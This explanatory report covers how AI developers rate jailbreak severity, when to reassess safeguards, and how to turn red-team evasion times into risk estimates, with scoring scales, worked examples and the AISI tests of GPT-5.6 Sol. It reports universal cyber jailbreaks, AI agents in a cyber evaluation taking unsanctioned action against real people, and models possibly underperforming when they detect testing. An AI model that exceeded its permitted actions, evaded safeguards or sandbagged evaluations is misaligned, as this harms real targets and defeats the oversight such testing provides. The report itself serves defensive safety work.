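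The classifiers should block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. The safety margin consists largely of low-risk requests, along with some benign ones.

A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request falls within the safety margin and is very unlikely to do harm. Anthropic puts the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this category. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic is most concerned about the third kind, universal jailbreaks.

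The margin gives the developer some room for error, but it inconveniences users. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. With a wide margin, more of the reported jailbreaks will reach only harmless material, so the number of reports is a poor measure of danger.

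The three kinds are a rough guide to severity. Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, since they limit what an attacker can do. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that they are still dangerous in high-risk domains. A rating has to consider more than breadth, because a narrow jailbreak that reliably gives correct instructions for one weapon may be worse than a broad one that yields only information found in a library.

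### Four criteria for severity

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks, as a first step towards a common standard it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
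|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

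Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in the harmful activity, so a jailbreak scores high if it helps even a professional hacker. Ease of weaponization concerns how much skill with language models someone needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak might help the best hackers but be so hard to use that few of them could get it to work.

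The cost of searching for a jailbreak gives an estimate of its discoverability. FAR.AI spent roughly $58 to find a working universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those two above $14,200. These figures depend on the search method. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, and an attacker may think of a new one. AI Frontiers mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

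#### Later versions

Anthropic's July document turned the criteria into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, staff assign CJS-0. Otherwise, they score all four criteria and add the results, and the total sets a minimum level. Staff may not lower that level, but they may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix will be ready soon.

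Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but one that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores four criteria from zero to three and groups them into severity and likelihood. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes a model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. Developers should still address a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary platform policies and security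 ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Both scales cover only cybersecurity, so the developer in the invented case could borrow the criteria for its pathogen report but would have to write its own scoring guide. Anthropic's draft sets no response time for any level, and neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari mentions one in the Forum's version. The closest thing to a deadline is Anthropic's promise, in its June proposal, to begin preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. But this promise applies only after Anthropic has confirmed the severity, so a developer that adopts it should also set a deadline for the checks. Otherwise, a slow review could delay the response by weeks.

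### Scoring two invented reports

Suppose a developer scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and receives two reports about its assistant. Report A describes a sentence, already posted on a public forum, that makes the assistant write attack code for one family of old web flaws. Existing tools write such code almost as well. Report B comes from a specialist who spent weeks developing a method that gets the assistant to give expert help with most kinds of cyberattack. The method takes a long, skilful conversation every time, and she has described the general idea at a conference but kept the details private.

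| Criterion | Report A: narrow and easy to use | Report B: broad and hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 |
| Product | 16 | 18 |

Report A ranks first if the scores are added, and report B if they are multiplied. The right method depends on what a point means. Multiplying makes sense if the scores are proportional to real quantities, so that a 4 means twice as much as a 2, because expected harm is roughly the damage an attack would do times the chance that it happens. If each point instead stands for a constant factor, such as a threefold increase in risk, adding points amounts to multiplying risks, and report A (3¹⁰) is three times as serious as report B (3⁹). Anthropic adds the scores and describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit, which fits this second meaning. Its reviewers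 would then have to remember that a two-point difference in capability gain is very large.

Multiplying and adding scores also handle zeros differently. If a trusted researcher keeps a jailbreak confidential, Anthropic's draft gives it a discoverability score of 0. Multiplying would then make the whole rating 0, however dangerous the jailbreak might be if it leaked. With adding, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still get 12 points out of 16 from the other criteria. Anthropic prevents this by ending the scoring when the capability gain is zero, and adds the scores in all other cases.

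Developers shouldn't treat either result as final. If the specialist publishes her method, the discoverability of report B rises from 2 to 4, which raises its sum to 11 and its product to 36 and puts it ahead of report A on both measures. Two reviewers could also easily differ by a point on any criterion, so a developer shouldn't leave report B until next month because it came second by one point.

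### What software security learned from CVSS

Software companies have faced a similar problem for much longer. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each software flaw from 0 to 10, so that vendors, customers and regulators can discuss its severity in the same terms. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

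The newsletter mainly criticises the use of CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first. The score measures how severe a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The newsletter cites research from the ACM, a society for computing professionals, which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to the newsletter, EPSS can provide the same risk coverage as a CVSS-based strategy for an eighth of the work, but it doesn't account for how important the affected system is.

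The four jailbreak criteria have some of the same gaps. They don't directly include whether anyone is using the jailbreak, though Anthropic's example of attacks on power grids suggests that the company would treat active use as extremely serious. A developer that hosts its own model can check for active use by searching its stored conversations, whereas a software vendor often can't see attacks on its customers' machines.

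The criteria also barely cover what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an assistant that can operate a company's servers than in one that answers questions about parcel deliveries. Kumari reports that Microsoft would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. For a developer that sells one model to thousands of customers, this probably means rating the jailbreak once and then raising the rating for the riskiest products.

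### Self-grading, moving baselines and combined findings

Developers have a reason to rate their own failures leniently, since a high rating may force them to restrict a profitable product. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level helps only after someone has scored the jailbreak honestly. A company that chooses the comparison models and runs the tests itself can end the assessment if it finds no capability gain.

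Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors keeping their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer that the scale be controlled by an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. Its author discloses having helped to found OWASP's own scoring project for AI. Under the Forum's version, no single company would control the scale, but the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, so the companies would still be writing the scale used to rate problems in their own systems.

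The developer arguably has to do the first rating, because it has the logs and can start within the hour. Outsiders can then check that rating. If the scale is public, the researcher who reported the jailbreak can score it too, and the plan can require an independent review whenever the two ratings differ by more than one level. Government testers could also check the rating, although their methods may be harder to examine. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House discussed a framework for the cyber risks of advanced models with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details.

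Comparing a model with others creates a different problem, because it can give every developer a reason not to act. Suppose that one jailbreak works on four companies' models and gives attackers an ability they didn't have before. Each company tests the other three models and finds that they give the same help. All four then follow the rule and score the capability gain as zero, so none of them fixes its model.

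The comparison has a sound purpose, because if an attacker can get the same help from a free tool, blocking it in one product inconveniences honest users and does little to stop the attacker. FAR.AI warns that people refused by one model can move to the next, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest models. But this is a reason for the four companies to act together. They could leave out of the baseline any help that other models give only because of the same jailbreak, and coordinate a fix through their information-sharing agreement.

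0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its score rises with the number of vendors and models that a jailbreak defeats. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models scores 6.95 out of 10. It would score 8.4 if it affected all of them and nothing else changed. The score doesn't measure whether the output would help an attacker, so a developer could sensibly record both numbers.

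Minor findings can also combine into a larger risk. A cyberattack may require finding a flaw, writing an exploit, avoiding detection and extracting data. Four narrow jailbreaks that each unlock one of these steps could together support the whole attack, even if each was rated low. Anthropic's draft allows staff to raise a jailbreak's rating when it links with other open findings and makes the combined risk materially worse.

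Someone still has to notice that separate findings can be combined in an attack. Twenty open findings form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to test by hand every time a report comes in. Staff can narrow the search by recording which step of an attack each jailbreak enables, then testing combinations that cover successive steps. This requires the developer to keep low-rated reports on file until it has fixed the weaknesses they describe.

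## When should new evidence lead to another assessment, and what does that involve?

Once staff have confirmed the researcher's jailbreak and rated its severity, the developer has to decide whether to test the safeguards again. Reassessing them after every report would exhaust the red team, but waiting for the next scheduled test could leave a serious weakness open for months. Developers can make most of these decisions in advance by including triggers for a new assessment in their response plan.

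The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes regular assessment the fourth step of its process, and has developers measure their safeguards against the written requirement rather than the last test's score. Safeguards can therefore weaken and still pass, or fail without weakening because the developer has tightened the requirement. AISI's summary of this step gives no interval between tests, so developers have to base the interval on their own estimates of risk.

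### Triggers by date, event and measurement

A calendar trigger starts regular tests on fixed dates. Nobody has to judge whether a test is necessary, so the trigger is hard to dispute. However, safeguards can fail the day after a test. If a developer tests every 90 days and nothing else reveals a failure, it goes unnoticed for 45 days on average and 90 at most.

The longest acceptable interval depends on how quickly a failure becomes dangerous. Let *L* be the time from the failure until risk crosses the developer's limit, *A* the length of an assessment and *C* the time needed for a correction. The interval *I* then has to satisfy:

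*I* + *A* + *C* ≤ *L*

In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, *L* is about three months and *C* is one month. They call *C* a grace period, the longest a developer allows itself between noticing rising risk and correcting it, and they describe the one-month figure as arbitrary. If an assessment takes two weeks, *I* can be at most 90 − 14 − 30 = 46 days, so quarterly tests would be too infrequent even in this fairly forgiving example. Clymer and colleagues would rather test continuously, perhaps through a bug bounty. A developer that tests only at intervals also has to estimate how much its safeguards may have weakened between tests, and they advise it to estimate cautiously.

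Some events can trigger another assessment at any time. In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute suggested testing again when a model exceeds the previous best on general capability, when the developer changes the system significantly, or when an outside development affects what users can get from it. Its examples of system changes include web search and longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. OpenAI followed this pattern in August 2026, when it updated GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July. It assessed the updated models and, based on the results, gave them the same safeguards as before.

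Outside developments are easier to miss because the developer's own product hasn't changed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers with similar defences then had a reason to test them, even if no one had sent them a report. AISI also found that AI agents score higher when evaluators give them more computing power, so an old jailbreak could become more dangerous if computing became cheaper.

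Developers cannot easily specify in advance which product changes are significant. Their plan can list a few that always are, such as a new tool or a change to the classifiers, and let staff exempt others if they record why. The plan should also cover the combined effect of small changes, because ten minor updates may alter a product as much as one major release, yet none would trigger another assessment if each were considered separately.

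A measured trigger goes off when a number reaches a level set in advance. For example, a developer might replay 500 known attacks every week, of which about 10 (2%) normally succeed. The count varies by chance, so a trigger can go off even if the true success rate hasn't changed. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, this would happen about four times a year with a trigger set at 15 successes, and about once in six years with one set at 20. If the true success rate doubled to 4%, the higher trigger would have roughly an even chance of going off each week, so the developer would usually detect the change within a week or two.

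Replaying old attacks can't show how hard it is to find a new one, so a developer also needs to track how long evasion takes. Clymer and colleagues turn that time into an estimate of risk. Let *U*(*t*) be a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm after *t* days of work with an unrestricted model, and *S*(*t*) the same chance with the safeguards in place. If the novice makes *Q* harmful requests a day and spends *E*(*r*) days evading the safeguards to get *r* requests answered, then:

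*S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*)

A novice who has to evade safeguards makes the same progress but takes longer. Suppose someone needs answers to 60 requests and makes two a day. With an unrestricted model, this takes 30 days. If evasion adds 90 days, it takes 120. A shared jailbreak that cuts evasion to 5 days reduces the total to 35. If 2% of would-be attackers would persist for 120 days and 20% would persist for 35, the jailbreak lets ten times as many people get that far.

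The developer can run this calculation backwards to find the evasion time at which risk would cross its limit, and set the trigger with some margin before that point. The margin has to cover the grace period, since risk may keep rising while staff work on a correction. Much of the calculation rests on expert guesses about who would attempt such harm and how long they would persist, so it makes sense to tie the trigger to evasion time, which a red team can measure, and to revisit the guesses separately.

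#### An illustrative set of triggers

The table gives one example trigger for each stream of evidence. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to choose its own.

| Stream | Trigger | Required step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | Staff confirm three cases within 30 days in which users got prohibited help on the same topic | Begin an additional assessment of the safeguards for that topic | 3 days after the third case |
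| Threat intelligence | Someone offers to sell a jailbreak for the assistant | Obtain it, if the law allows, and try it on the live system; begin an additional assessment if it works | 5 days after staff learn of the offer |
| User reports | Two unconnected users report the same public jailbreak | Try to reproduce it and search stored conversations for it | 24 hours after the second report |
| External research | A reported jailbreak gets answers to more than half of 50 prohibited requests | Begin an additional assessment of all safeguards in that domain and put holding measures in place | 3 days after the report arrives |

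The monitoring trigger counts confirmed cases because most flags are false alarms. The deadline for external research runs from the day the report arrives, so a developer can't gain time by checking the report slowly. The researcher's pathogen text would set off that trigger if it worked on 26 of the 50 requests.

Staff must act when a trigger is met, but they should also be able to start an assessment for other reasons. For example, a jailbreak that works on only one request would not meet the trigger in the last row, but it would still be worth examining if it reliably produced correct instructions for a dangerous step.

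### What drug safety does with a signal

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A company may test a medicine on a few thousand people before approval, so a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably appear only afterwards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains how to handle such evidence in Module IX of its guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices, which cover the monitoring of medicines for side effects. The evidence starts as a "signal", which is information suggesting that a medicine may cause some effect, or a new aspect of a known one. The possibility must be likely enough to justify checking.

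Reviewers first validate the signal by checking that the records contain enough evidence to justify further analysis. They then prioritise it according to how serious the effect is and how many patients it could reach. The EMA's safety committee carries out a full assessment only after these two steps. It weighs the available evidence and may recommend a new warning or a further study, or conclude that routine monitoring is enough.

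Statistics can reveal a possible problem long before anyone knows the cause. Suppose 40 of 2,000 reports about one medicine mention liver damage, or 2%, compared with 0.5% of the reports about all other medicines. The fourfold difference justifies a closer look, but the medicine may be harmless. Its patients may have had liver disease already, or a newspaper story may have prompted more people to report. AI developers can likewise require less evidence to investigate than to act, and can check and rank the evidence before starting a full assessment.

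AI safeguards differ from drug safety because attackers are trying to make the safeguards fail, and when they read about a patch they try something else. Nobody is trying to cause a drug's side effects. Some people do tamper with painkillers to abuse them, but liver damage in ordinary patients doesn't change in response to a new warning label. Waiting for another hundred reports usually improves the evidence about a drug, but with AI it also gives attackers time to copy a working jailbreak. An additional assessment of AI safeguards therefore has to include a deliberate search for the next attack, since an analysis of past reports would miss it.

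### Running an additional assessment

#### Finding the claim in doubt

It helps to start from the original argument for releasing the system and ask which part the new evidence contradicts. Otherwise, staff may rerun the tests they know best, get the same good results, and learn nothing about the new problem. Clymer and colleagues break their safety case into separate claims, which makes the contradicted part easier to find. The table uses their claims, with illustrative evidence and tests.

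| Claim in the safety case | Evidence that would cast doubt on it | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble those that attackers would make | Monitoring finds misuse on a topic missing from the test set | Red-teaming with new requests on that topic |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the live ones | A jailbreak fails in the test environment but works in the product | The same attacks on the live product |
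| Members of the red team are more capable than novices and have at least the same resources | An amateur quickly finds something that the team missed | A search by new testers with newer methods |
| Account bans cost attackers time | Criminals sell ready-made accounts cheaply | An attempt to get past the identity checks |

In the invented case, the developer might have justified releasing its assistant by arguing that an expert needs 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak for pathogen questions. The email suggests that the red team missed an easier one. If the researcher is an experienced specialist who spent 300 hours on it, the original estimate may still be right, and the main question becomes how many people could obtain the text.

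A new assessment should use tests that suit the claim being checked. OpenAI predicted how GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, would behave in ordinary use by having it rewrite the last answer in a sample of old ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the models' risks and safeguards, forecasts that prohibited sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, an increase the company considered acceptable. This is a sensible way to check a product update, but it would reveal little about a new jailbreak, because few of the old conversations would contain one.

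#### Updating the red team

A red team that missed an attack may miss it again, so the developer should bring in new testers who know other methods. The testers' incentives matter just as much. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, replacing those who do much worse than the others, and hiring nobody who owns shares in the company, since shareholders have a financial reason not to find anything.

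If the same testers repeat an assessment with the same requests, the safeguards will look weaker than they are. Testers who have already got an answer to a harmful request know what the right answer looks like, which helps them spot and fix mistakes by the model that a novice couldn't. The developer can correct for this by writing new requests.

Training the safeguards on the red team's attacks creates the opposite error, because the safeguards may learn to stop little besides those attacks. Clymer and colleagues therefore allow such training only through the routine patching that also happens in deployment. For the same reason, a developer that has patched the researcher's text should test the patch on variations that nobody used to build it.

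#### Testing the product that people use

The red team should attack the system as deployed, with its classifiers, account bans and daily patches in place. OpenAI says its jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 tests the model without the full set of production safeguards. That evaluation helps measure one layer, but its results can't confirm or refute a claim about the whole system.

Even a faithful copy of the product can give misleading results if testers use it differently from attackers. Suppose the developer patches its classifiers every 24 hours and a tester finds a universal jailbreak in the morning. The tester can get through all the harmful requests by evening, while a real novice might be able to use only three answers that day before going back to the laboratory. Clymer and colleagues solve this by also running the patch whenever a tester has had three requests answered. Bans would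 leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks, so testers keep their accounts and the developer adds the time they would have lost to each ban.

These tests can also cause harm. AISI reported in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its testing environment. A developer that tests a jailbroken agent needs to run the test with the product's real safeguards in place, but it should keep the agent away from real targets.

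#### Bringing in outsiders

Outside testers have less reason to protect the product, and they bring methods the company's staff may not know. How much they find depends on what the developer lets them see. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately.

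Arranging an outside assessment takes time because the assessors need contracts, accounts and a secure place to work, so a developer should sign the contracts before release. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills in which staff practise responding to a new weakness. A drill would show whether an outside team can start within a week.

#### Setting an end date

AISI's 2024 essay sorts tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. Worrying results in one tier lead to testing in the next. AISI designed the tiers mainly for when time is short before a release, and it does not say how often the quick tests miss dangers that slower ones would find. In the invented case, the developer already has a confirmed jailbreak, so it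 could reasonably skip the quick tests.

The end date should also leave time for a meaningful search. Suppose the developer wants to show that finding a universal jailbreak still takes an expert more than 200 hours on average. If testers found jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 200 hours, the chance of finding none in *h* hours would be e^(−*h*/200). This falls to 5% at about 600 hours, so five testers working 40 hours a week would need three weeks. Real searches aren't this regular, because one good idea can replace months of effort. The 600 hours are therefore a minimum, and finding no jailbreak in that time wouldn't prove that the safeguards are strong.

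#### Recording the result

The developer should record the claim in doubt, the tests, the version tested, and how the findings affect the original argument for release. It isn't enough to record that the jailbreak was fixed. If the developer used to claim that evasion takes 200 hours and now believes it takes 40, it has to put the new figure into its risk estimate and check whether the total risk is still below the limit.

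OpenAI keeps an internal report on its safeguards, which includes details that could help attackers, and publishes a summary. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on the internal report for its recommendation before GPT-5.6 became generally available. After another assessment, a developer could add a dated entry to a report like this, and the law may also require the developer to update what it has told a regulator.

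### Holding measures while the tests run

A holding measure is a temporary step that lowers risk until the assessment is finished. The developer might block the researcher's text, make the pathogen classifier stricter, or allow advanced biology questions only from verified laboratories. It could also restrict individual accounts. OpenAI's options for suspicious accounts include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, and suspension.

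Whether a developer needs holding measures depends mainly on whether someone could do serious harm before the assessment ends. A three-week assessment may be safe without them if an attacker would need six months of laboratory work and the jailbreak is still private. The developer needs them at once if the jailbreak lets people attack computer networks within hours, or if somebody is already using it or has posted it publicly. Blocking one piece of text has almost no effect on honest users, so a developer could do that in every case and decide case by case only on broad restrictions.

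Holding measures can distort the assessment they accompany. If the developer makes its classifier stricter before the red team starts, the team will test the stricter version. Its results won't show whether the original safeguards were adequate, or whether it would be safe to restore them. The developer can avoid this by keeping a private copy of the earlier configuration and testing both.

Each measure also needs an expiry date or a named person who can lift it. Otherwise a temporary block may stay in place for years because nobody wants responsibility for removing it, and biology students will keep getting refusals.

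### Four possible results

An additional assessment can end in one of four ways:

- Safeguards confirmed. The jailbreak doesn't undermine the original claim, for example because it works only on harmless questions. The developer lifts the holding measures and records why.
- Safeguards confirmed with changes. The system meets its requirement after a specific change, such as a retrained classifier, and the developer has tested the changed version.
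- Safeguards insufficient. The developer makes a finding of insufficiency under a rule that it set in advance.
- Undecided. The end date arrives and the evidence supports neither conclusion.

Undecided results are probably common, because each fix creates a new version that somebody has to test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this happened with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The updates may have solved the problem, but the outside evidence covered only an earlier version.

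A developer that can keep selling a product for as long as it is unsure about the safeguards has little reason to find out whether they are sufficient, so a plan should press it to resolve an undecided result. At a minimum, the holding measures should stay in place, and the developer should write down which test would settle the question and who will run it. It might then get one extension of, say, two weeks. If the result is still undecided after that, under the strictest rule the developer would have to treat the safeguards as insufficient.

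Under the strict rule, staff who know that "undecided" leads to restrictions may be tempted to declare the safeguards confirmed after a shallow test. A developer could also face restrictions because of a delay caused by outside testers. A narrower default would partly address these problems. If doubt remains only about pathogen questions, the developer could restrict those and leave everything else running.

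### The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example of outside assessment, although the reported rounds took place before general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) explains that the company first offered the models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI published the full system card on 9 July, when the models became broadly available.

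AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of its monitoring model, and how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and developed ways to exploit them. AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model seemed to perform as well on public tests of hacking ability as it had before the jailbreak.

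By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones, and OpenAI committed to more testing. All this comes from OpenAI. As of late October 2026, AISI's list of posts had no separate entry on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings are probably reliable, since a company has little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in its own product, but outsiders can't check how thorough the fixes were.

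Other tests were more reassuring. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system over more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. However, the fall from 10% to zero applies to a single attack, and AISI's results suggest that a skilled team could have found others.

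OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, but says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. AISI's testers needed only a few hours, which does not clearly show that OpenAI missed this aim, because they could see far more than an ordinary attacker, who would have to work without the classifier labels and might lose an account. Nobody has published how long the same experts would take with ordinary access, so the evidence on cyber misuse is closer to "undecided" than to "confirmed with changes". The obvious next step would be a test under ordinary conditions.

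## When does the evidence show that safeguards are insufficient?

After an additional assessment, someone has to decide whether the test results show that the safeguards are insufficient. Staff who haven't agreed on a standard beforehand can reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak. In a response plan, the developer can base a finding of insufficiency on an unmet requirement, an estimate of risk, or a false premise in the safety case.

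| Standard | What staff have to show | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken requirement | An attack does something that the requirement rules out, such as unlocking a whole class of harmful requests | Staff can often check it within a day | Safeguards can fail it when the danger is small |
| Risk above a threshold | The system adds more expected harm than the developer allows | It measures the harm that the safeguards exist to prevent | Many of the inputs are expert guesses |
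| Failed premise | A claim in the argument for release is false | It identifies the part of the argument that needs replacing | A premise can fail without making the system dangerous |

The simplest requirement is that no universal jailbreak exists, but whether a system appears to meet it depends on who tests it and how hard they search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but testers at the UK AI Security Institute found one.

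The requirement also doesn't account for how useful the answers are. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice.

A more useful requirement includes a number, for example that a skilled tester must need at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Staff can still check this fairly easily, but the developer needs a reason to choose 200 hours over 20 or 2,000. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as the main difficulty, since developers need to know how a safeguard's measured strength corresponds to the level of risk. They need a model of the risk to work that out.

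### From the red team's hours to expected deaths

Clymer and colleagues provide a model that estimates uplift, the difference between the harm expected with the safeguarded assistant and the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist. A developer using this standard finds its safeguards insufficient when uplift exceeds a threshold or is about to exceed it.

The model starts with the red team's curves of effort against success, which Clymer and colleagues call evasion-cost curves. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as an unrestricted model's answer). A separate team measures the time lost to account bans, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't try. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to more requests than any tester reached. This gives *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* requests answered, which varies from person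 to person.

The other inputs come from experts on the threat, who draw on tests of the model's capabilities for some of them:

- *a* is the number of attempts a year. An attempt is a case in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.
- *D* is the expected damage if an attempt succeeds.
- *f*(*t*) is the distribution of effort, which gives the share of attempts that last for a time *t*.
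- *N*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds with no AI assistant. Clymer and colleagues call a curve of this kind a time-cost curve.
- *U*(*t*) is the same chance with an unrestricted assistant.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day.

From *U*(*t*), *Q* and *E*(*r*), the developer calculates *S*(*t*), the chance of success with the safeguards in place. It uses the relation given earlier for setting triggers, *S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*). Uplift then follows from three formulas:

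Uplift = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

*R*(post) = *aD* ∫ *S*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*(none) = *aD* ∫ *N*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Each integral runs from zero to infinity and gives an average success rate, weighted by how common attempts of each length are. Multiplying that rate by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected harm per year.

The formula for *R*(none) corrects what appears to be a misprint in the May 2025 version of the paper, which has *U*(*t*), the curve for the unrestricted assistant, where the paper's definitions require *N*(*t*). The printed formula could never give an uplift above zero, because broken safeguards leave an assistant at most as dangerous as an unrestricted one. A developer using it could lose its safeguards completely and its estimate would still not cross the threshold.

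The model needs one more correction if the safeguards are very strong. As *E*(*r*) grows, *S*(*t*) falls towards zero and can drop below *N*(*t*). This would imply that an assistant that refuses everything makes the world safer, because would-be attackers spend months trying to get help from it. Some might, but most would presumably give up and use other sources. A cautious developer can replace *S*(*t*) with *N*(*t*) wherever *S*(*t*) is lower.

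#### A worked example

Suppose that 10 people a year attempt a biological attack and that each successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The next table sorts the attempts into three groups by length and gives an invented success rate for each group. The last column shows the rates after someone posts a jailbreak that makes evading the safeguards much faster.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with safeguards | Success after the jailbreak |
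|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 120 days | 25% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 360 days | 5% | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Weighted average | | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

The expected deaths per year are:

- with no AI: 10 × 1,000 × 0.5% = 50
- with safeguards: 10 × 1,000 × 1% = 100
- after the jailbreak: 10 × 1,000 × 2% = 200

Before the jailbreak, uplift is 100 − 50 = 50 deaths a year. Afterwards, it is 200 − 50 = 150. If the developer's threshold is 100, the jailbreak makes the safeguards insufficient.

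The subtraction matters because the developer is answerable only for the risk its assistant adds. Total risk was already 100 deaths a year before the jailbreak, but half of that would have existed without the assistant.

The most persistent attackers account for 5% of attempts but 70% of the risk while the safeguards work. The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on how many people would keep trying for a year, which is one of the hardest inputs to estimate.

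### How much the guesses matter

Developers have to guess how many people will try to start an epidemic next year, because no experiment can measure it. A guess could be badly wrong for a decade without the developer seeing any sign of it, because successful attacks are rare. In the example, an uplift of 50 deaths a year amounts to one additional successful attack every 20 years, and the jailbreak raises this to about one every seven years.

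Even the capability tests are hard to interpret. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the evidence on biological uplift as ambiguous and uneven across the stages of an attack. Models provide a lot of information, but the evidence that they help someone complete the whole process is weak and inconsistent. A model may also do worse in a trial because it detects that it is being tested.

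The threshold can be as arbitrary as the estimate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000 and lists deriving this number as an open problem.

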